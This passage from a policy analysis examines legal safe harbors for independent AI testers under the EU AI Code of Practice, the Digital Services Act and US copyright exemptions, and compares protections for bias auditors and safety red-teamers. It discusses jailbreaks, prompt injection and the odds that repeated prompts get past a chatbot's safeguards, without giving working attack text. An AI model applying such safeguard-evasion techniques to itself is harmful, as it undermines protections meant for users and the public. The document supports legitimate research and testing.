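The European Union has come closest to telling developers not to retaliate against testers. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter, which covers the most capable models, agree to give enough independent outside evaluators free access to those models. They also agree not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against those evaluators over their tests or published findings.

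Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an account, so the code combines a legal safe harbor with a technical one. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days, which is much shorter than the usual 90 days in software security.

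For the people it covers, this goes further than the policies developers publish for outside testers generally. But the company selects those people from applicants, using criteria it must publish. The commitment not to retaliate refers to these evaluators, so it may not protect a stranger who tests the same model through an ordinary account. The code is also about large-scale dangers. Every signatory must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The résumé researcher would struggle to show that a two-point gap in hiring recommendations belongs among them.

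Developers can also decline to sign, as Meta did. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Stanford HAI cites the EU's Digital Services Act as an example of governments requiring protection for independent research. The act is binding, but it was not written for AI evaluation. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers access to certain data. A national regulator can approve researchers to see internal data for studies of risks to society, and other qualified researchers can ask for public data. These rules can override a company's terms. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves.

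A chatbot comes under these rules only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine. Even then, researchers have a right only to data about how people use the service and what it shows them. That right would have helped the NYU team that studied political advertisements on Facebook, but it wouldn't clearly entitle anyone to send a chatbot 48,048 invented résumés, and it doesn't permit attacks on safeguards.

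### Comparing the legal tools

Governments have four main ways to protect outside testers. They can tell prosecutors not to bring charges, write a defence into a statute, impose conditions on developers, or approve particular testers.

| Tool | Example | Whom it binds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging policy | The Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research | Federal prosecutors | State charges, lawsuits by companies, account bans |
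| Statutory defence | Arkansas's exemption for adversarial testing | Prosecutors and courts applying that state's law | Federal charges, account bans |
| Condition on developers | The EU code's rule against retaliation | Developers that sign | Criminal charges, lawsuits by other people, testers the developer didn't select |
| Approved tester | Britain's testing defence, still without regulations | Prosecutors and courts, once regulations exist | Anyone without approval, access to the model |

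A charging policy is the fastest protection to adopt, since a department can write one without waiting for a legislature, but it is also the easiest to withdraw. That may be tolerable for most red teaming, because prosecution is unlikely anyway and the policy mainly reassures cautious university lawyers. It is a more serious problem for CSAM testing, where the penalties are severe and testers would be creating evidence against themselves while relying on a policy that the next administration could cancel.

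A statutory defence is harder to repeal, and courts have to apply it. The legislature can also extend it to lawsuits by companies, as the Knight Institute's draft bill for social media would have done. But like that bill, it may leave the tester to prove her case in court after someone has accused her. Clear conditions would reduce that risk, such as a requirement to report an illegal image within a day and keep no copy.

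Only a condition on developers deals directly with account bans, the most common penalty. Legislators could impose it on every large developer, or governments could put it in their purchasing contracts. It would need an enforcer, because a company can give another reason for closing an account. It would probably also need an emergency exception letting a developer suspend a suspicious account first and review it soon afterwards. Major developers have accepted a ban on retaliation in the EU code, at least for evaluators they have selected. Their willingness to extend it to people they have not selected is untested.

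Requiring a regulator's prior approval makes sense for material so dangerous or harmful that nobody should handle it on their own judgment. Few people would want a law that let anyone generate child abuse images and claim afterward that it was research. But approval would be a poor general rule, because a government could refuse its critics or take months to decide, and most chatbot testing involves nothing that justifies the delay.

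The tools also work better together. A charity that tests a hosted image generator for CSAM needs government approval to avoid prosecution, and it needs a condition that stops the developer from closing the charity's account. Britain has legislated for the approval but has not finished putting it in place, and section 111 does not include the condition on developers. The EU code includes that condition but cannot excuse a crime under a member state's law.

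## Whether bias researchers and safety red-teamers need the same protections

Bias researchers and safety red-teamers need the same basic protection from lawsuits and account bans, but a rule written for one group can fail to protect the other. A bias researcher mostly needs permission to ask thousands of harmless questions and publish the results, while a red-teamer may need only one answer, which may be too dangerous to publish. The 2024 copyright proceeding probably produced the most detailed public argument about whether one rule can serve both.

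### From bias to trustworthiness

Jonathan Weiss's petition asked only for permission to research bias. HackerOne's *Short Comment to US Copyright Office* (2023) supported the petition but asked for the permission to also cover tests for discrimination and "other harmful or undesirable outputs".

The Hacking Policy Council drafted an exemption for "alignment" research, then replaced that word with "trustworthiness" in March 2024. Harley Geiger, the council's founder, explained the change at a hearing the next month (transcript in US Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing*, 2024). He said that alignment generally means keeping AI consistent with society's norms. Either word could have worked, but standards bodies had defined trustworthiness more firmly. The term appears in an AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and in an international standard.

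The new word covered much more research. Geiger argued that a model is unreliable if it copies protected works when its developer never intended it to, and that reliability is part of trustworthiness. On that view, Marcus and Southen's tests of Midjourney would qualify. Weiss's original request would have covered the résumé researcher, but probably not Marcus and Southen or the red-teamer with the extremist leaflets.

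Some opponents accepted that the research was valuable. Morgan Reed, president of ACT | The App Association, told the hearing that bias testing was "really important". But he doubted that copyright law was the right place to protect it and worried that each expansion of the request raised new questions.

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, accepted trustworthiness research as one category. She cited as an example *Do Anything Now*, a study in which Xinyue Shen and colleagues used nearly the same methods for thirteen kinds of forbidden content, according to the U.S. Copyright Office.

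That example supports a narrower conclusion than the one she drew. All thirteen tests measured whether a jailbreak could obtain forbidden content, and none compared how a model treats two groups of people. The study is good evidence that testing for hate speech works much like testing for malware. It offers little evidence about the résumé researcher, who asks a permitted question and compares the answers. Perlmutter did not need to analyze the difference further, because she refused the exemption on other grounds.

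### Can bias be a security flaw?

As a fallback, NTIA suggested interpreting the existing security exemption to cover some biased or harmful output. The agency feared that a narrower interpretation would also deter researchers whose projects may or may not count as security work.

Senator Mark Warner wanted a similar result but asked for new wording. He urged the Copyright Office to consider expanding the exemption to "both security and safety flaws", with safety defined to include bias.

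Perlmutter declined NTIA's suggestion, partly because she thought that the existing and proposed exemptions covered distinct uses.

NTIA's reading fits red teaming better than bias research, because a biased answer doesn't break through any barrier. The exemption's reference to "safety" is more promising for bias research, since an applicant who loses a job because of her name has been harmed. But David Taylor, who represented the DVD licensing body at the hearing, pointed out that supporters of the security exemption had given examples of the harm they meant, and he saw none in this record.

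A bias researcher who relied on NTIA's reading might not find out until she was in court whether the judge agreed with it. She would be much safer if the rule named bias or used words that plainly include it, as HackerOne did with "unintended outcome" in its 2026 framework.

### The case for one rule

The same contracts restrict bias researchers and safety red-teamers, and the same companies can close their accounts. It is also unclear how laws written before chatbots existed apply to their work, and neither group can count on the protections that security researchers have won.

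Supporters of the copyright exemption therefore drafted a single definition. Their definition, in *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, 2024), covers good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". The researcher must work in an environment designed to avoid harm, use the results mainly to make the system more trustworthy, and not help anyone infringe copyright. The supporters took these safeguards from existing exemptions. NTIA endorsed nearly the same text.

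A single rule can demand different precautions for different tests. A requirement to avoid harm asks very little of someone who collects yes-or-no answers about invented applicants. It would demand much more of someone who extracts instructions for making a nerve agent, probably including storing them securely and not publishing them. The drafters did not say this explicitly, but it is a natural reading of their text.

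The two kinds of research also overlap. In Geiger's main example at the hearing, a researcher who studies discrimination uses prompt injection, a way of getting instructions past a system's controls, and loses her account. Josh Harguess, chief of AI security at Cranium AI, said red teaming can reveal bias as well as security flaws.

Some projects are both bias research and safety red-teaming. For example, a researcher might ask a chatbot for bomb-making instructions in ten languages to find out whether its safeguards protect speakers of some languages less well than others. She would be testing for unequal treatment by trying to obtain dangerous output. If a single rule covered both kinds of research, nobody would have to classify her project as one or the other.

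Simple rules matter most to people without lawyers or contacts at the companies. Shayne Longpre told the hearing that a company might have one or two people to answer researchers' emails, while thousands of researchers wanted to study uses in law, medicine and education. Complicated rules would probably favour laboratories with connections to the company, because they could ask what the rules meant.

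Safety advocates who have joined this debate have mostly asked for protection that covers both groups. A call for new laws on the Federation of American Scientists website asks Congress to enable "independent AI safety and trustworthiness researchers" together. It argues that small corporate safety teams cannot evaluate the full range of risks from a general-purpose technology.

### What bias researchers need

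Consumer Reports (2022) describes four ways to audit an algorithm for harm. In a code audit, the auditor examines the program. In a scraping audit, software collects the system's outputs. A crowdsourced audit relies on volunteers, and a sock puppet audit on invented users. Outside researchers can seldom see a hosted chatbot's code, so they are left with the last three, each of which can conflict with a rule written for security research.

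Invented users are the clearest case. Amit Elazari, who runs the policy firm OpenPolicy, told the hearing that auditors invent users with different attributes to see whether a system treats them differently, as the researchers in *Sandvig v. Barr* planned to do. Many websites prohibit users from giving false information. A safe harbor that protects "testing" without mentioning false profiles could leave an auditor unsure whether it waives that prohibition.

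Longpre and colleagues' model promise requires a tester to delete other people's private data, which is sensible if she comes across a customer database by accident. But an auditor may want real job seekers to donate their conversations with a chatbot, because invented users can miss the ways people actually write. She needs a rule that lets her keep data people have knowingly given her, as long as she stores it securely. The Knight Institute's draft bill for social media already allowed such donations.

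A bias researcher may also have to test systems run by businesses other than the model's developer. A hiring model can behave differently once an employer adds its own instructions and chooses which applicants the model screens. An audit of the model without those instructions could miss a bias that they create, or find one that they correct. The U.S. Copyright Office notes HackerOne's concern, raised in the copyright proceeding, that a developer might join a research programme or a bias bounty while the businesses that run its system do not. Protection for bias research would need to bind those businesses as well. By contrast, a red-teamer testing whether a chatbot will describe a nerve agent can usually learn a great deal from the developer's own version.

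Bias research can involve a digital lock. Michael Ayers, who represented the licensing body for Blu-ray encryption, asked at the hearing whether the exemption would cover research on a disc player whose AI sharpened pictures differently for people of different races. Geiger called it a "terrific example" of research that he wanted to protect. Ayers replied that the test would affect encrypted systems and require more than a fake identity. The tester might then need an exemption from Section 1201, although the chatbot testers in the record probably didn't need one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that some techniques for testing AI may still risk liability under that law.

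### What red-teamers need

Some red-teaming produces output that is dangerous in itself. A bias researcher's list of model answers about invented applicants harms nobody if it leaks, but a red-teamer's working recipe for a nerve agent could harm people. A few kinds of output, such as child abuse images, are also illegal to make or possess, and a company's promise is not enough to protect researchers from prosecution.

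Red-teamers also look more like the people companies want to stop. Reed told the hearing that a red-teamer who doesn't contact the company in advance is "essentially a potentially malicious hacker". He described blocking such a person's credit card and email address as good security practice.

Companies have a different reason to be suspicious of bias researchers. Steven Englund, who spoke for the Joint Creators, said that rate limits share a service's capacity among its customers, and that someone who exceeds them may be taking "scarce resources" from others. Longpre answered that the suspended researchers he knew of had paid for their accounts. That answers the objection fairly well for the résumé researcher, who can also slow down her script, and a company could settle most disputes with bias researchers by agreeing on a volume and a price. Payment doesn't reassure a company about a red-teamer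 who asks for a nerve agent, because the company still has to decide whether to trust her.

The two groups also differ in how they publish. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the jailbreak researchers in the record limited the risk by adding warnings, giving only a few examples, or shortening and redacting model outputs. They may also need to delay publication while developers fix the flaw.

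Delaying publication does much less good for bias findings than for jailbreaks. A stranger can use a published jailbreak within minutes, but can do little with the finding that a model underrates older applicants. During the delay, employers may keep using the model and rejecting people. A short delay still gives the company time to check the statistics and may prevent a mistake from being published. But the usual 90 days would be hard to justify for a hiring model in daily use.

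### One comparison, with numbers

The difference in volume is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recommends 50% of white applicants for interview and 45% of equally qualified Black applicants. The researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap, and accepts a 5% risk of reporting a gap where none exists. The standard approximation for the number of applicants in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,560

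The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The middle bracket measures how much the answers vary by luck, and 0.05 is the gap. The researcher needs about 3,120 questions in total across the two groups.

Smaller gaps require far larger samples because the formula divides by the square of the gap. To detect a difference between 50% and 48%, which is close to the gap Gao and colleagues found in GPT-3.5-turbo, she would need about 9,800 applicants in each group. Matching the résumés can reduce the number considerably. If the model gave different answers to the two versions in only a tenth of pairs, about 310 pairs would be enough to detect the five-point gap. But she won't know that proportion before she starts, so she has to plan for more pairs.

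If her account allowed 100 questions every three hours, sending all 3,120 would take nearly four days without a break. She would need a script to send them, and the company might notice the traffic long before she had a result.

A red-teamer may need only one prompt to get past the safeguards. If each prompt has an independent 5% chance of working, forty attempts give her an 87% chance of at least one success. She could finish in an afternoon, but the prompt that works is also the one most likely to get her banned.

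A ban therefore damages the two projects differently. If the company closes the bias researcher's account after 1,000 of her 3,120 questions, her chance of detecting the five-point gap falls from 80% to about 35%. She may have to start again, especially if the company has changed the model in the meantime. A red-teamer banned after a success still has her finding, but she loses the chance to check that the prompt works reliably and, later, to test whether the company has fixed the flaw.

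The contrast is weaker when a red-teamer wants to show that a model is safe. If 300 independent attempts all fail, she can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%, and showing that it is lower still takes more attempts. She also needs repeated trials to report how often a jailbreak works, as Longpre and colleagues' standard flaw report requires. A large red-teaming study combines the high query volume of bias research with the suspicious prompts of red-teaming, so the researchers running it may need both kinds of protection.

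### Lessons from bounties for algorithmic harms

Bias researchers were considering what to borrow from software security before ChatGPT appeared. In *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms*, written for the Algorithmic Justice League, which studies how AI harms people, Kenway, François and colleagues asked whether bug bounties could help people find and stop harm caused by algorithms. Smith (2022), in *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms*, dates the report to January 2022 and says it includes a case study of Twitter's bias bounty.

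Twitter had invited people to look for bias in the software that cropped pictures in users' feeds. Other companies had also broadened what they counted as a bug. Rockstar Games offered bounties for systematic errors in the software that accused its players of cheating, and Google and Facebook had programmes for reporting data abuse. Kenway and colleagues found that companies were making these changes without clear best practices.

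Their findings support protecting bias researchers but are also a reason not to copy the whole security model. A bounty is useful only if the company has people who can assess a report and act on it. Security teams already have a process for this, while a company that receives a report about racial bias may not know who should handle it.

Kenway and colleagues also caution against favoring technical skill so much that it excludes community advocates and people from outside computer science. A tenants' group might be the first to notice that a housing algorithm treats its members badly, even if none of them can program. A safe harbor that required a university post or a record of security research would not protect that group.

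Their sharpest criticism is of secrecy. Bounty platforms depend on the companies that pay them, and those companies typically have the right not to disclose a report. Kenway and colleagues argue that this inclines the platforms to favour the companies' interests when deciding what to release. Smith summarises one of their recommendations as protecting adversarial research and guaranteeing "some form of public disclosure".

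It is often reasonable for red-teamers to keep a flaw secret to allow time for a fix, but secrecy can defeat the purpose of bias research, because rejected applicants cannot complain about discrimination they don't know about. Someone who audits a hiring tool to help rejected applicants seek compensation might also fail the usual test of good faith, because a company could argue that she isn't mainly trying to improve its product.

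Blili-Hamelin and colleagues drew on the Algorithmic Justice League's work when they backed the 2024 open letter, which asked for joint protection of safety and trustworthiness research. The league's concerns are compatible with a joint safe harbor, provided it does not give companies control over publication.

### A single rule, a common core or separate regimes

Lawmakers or companies could write one broad rule for everyone, give all good-faith researchers the same core protections with extra conditions for hazardous subjects, or write separate rules for bias research and safety red-teaming. The judgments in the last two columns are inferences from the proposals and from the differences between the two kinds of work.

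| Design | Closest examples | Who would gain most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad rule | The copyright exemption that NTIA supported; HackerOne's 2026 framework | Independent testers, and people whose projects mix bias and safety | Companies may reject it because of a few very dangerous subjects |
| Common core with extra conditions | Parts of Longpre and colleagues' proposals | Bias researchers, and red-teamers who study ordinary harms | Someone has to decide which subjects are hazardous |
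| Separate regimes | OpenAI's biological-risk bounty; Britain's authorised testers | Approved red-teamers, and bias auditors if a law gave them access | Mixed projects may have no protection |

The Hacking Policy Council, the academics who joined it and NTIA all favoured the broad rule, at least for copyright. A broad rule works well there because a company could still suspend a dangerous account, as Geiger stressed at the hearing. A broad rule against account bans would be more demanding, because a company would have to leave an account open while its user produced dangerous material. Their support for a broad copyright rule is therefore weak evidence that they would support a broad rule for accounts.

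Separate regimes already exist by default. A company may invite red-teamers to look for biological risks and offer bias researchers nothing. This suits the company, which gets help with the dangers it worries about most and keeps control over the results. Reed described another form of separate regime, in which agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration work with industry on AI in their own fields. A health regulator would probably judge a medical chatbot better than a general safe-harbor office could.

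Bias researchers might also gain from a law of their own. The Consumer Reports recommendations cover computer crime, contract and copyright, but also access and publication mandates, civil rights, privacy and consumer protection. A civil-rights law could require an employer to let auditors test its hiring software, which is more than any safe harbor offers. Safety researchers might prefer a separate law because legislators who disagree about bias might still agree about biological weapons. This is speculation, and separate laws could instead be harder to pass if splitting the supporters weakened them.

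Separate regimes for bias research and safety red-teaming are a problem for studies that fall between them. A researcher who tests bomb-making prompts in ten languages could apply to the safety programme, which might reject her because she is studying fairness, or rely on the bias rule, which might exclude dangerous output. A researcher studying bias in résumé screening could also move into red-teaming partway through her study, if the model refuses to judge an applicant and she rewords the question.

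A common core of protections handles these cases better. Everyone who tests in good faith would get the promise not to sue and reasonable protection against bans. The core would allow scripts up to a stated volume, invented profiles, and data that volunteers agree to share, and it would let researchers publish after a short, fixed delay. Researchers who seek output on a few specified subjects, whatever they call their research, would also have to register or get approval beforehand, store the output securely and agree to a longer delay before publishing.

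The list of hazardous subjects is the weak point, because a company might add anything embarrassing to it. Midjourney, for example, could have called copied film frames hazardous because they exposed it to lawsuits. Outsiders should therefore help write the list, and it should include only material that is illegal to possess or that could help someone cause mass casualties. Extremist leaflets are a harder case because they can do harm, but similar material is already easy to find, so the ordinary rule seems sufficient wherever testing for them is legal.

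Under this design, the researcher testing ten languages would need approval for her bomb-making prompts even though she is studying fairness. She would not need approval to compare the chatbot's answers to questions about loans in the same ten languages.
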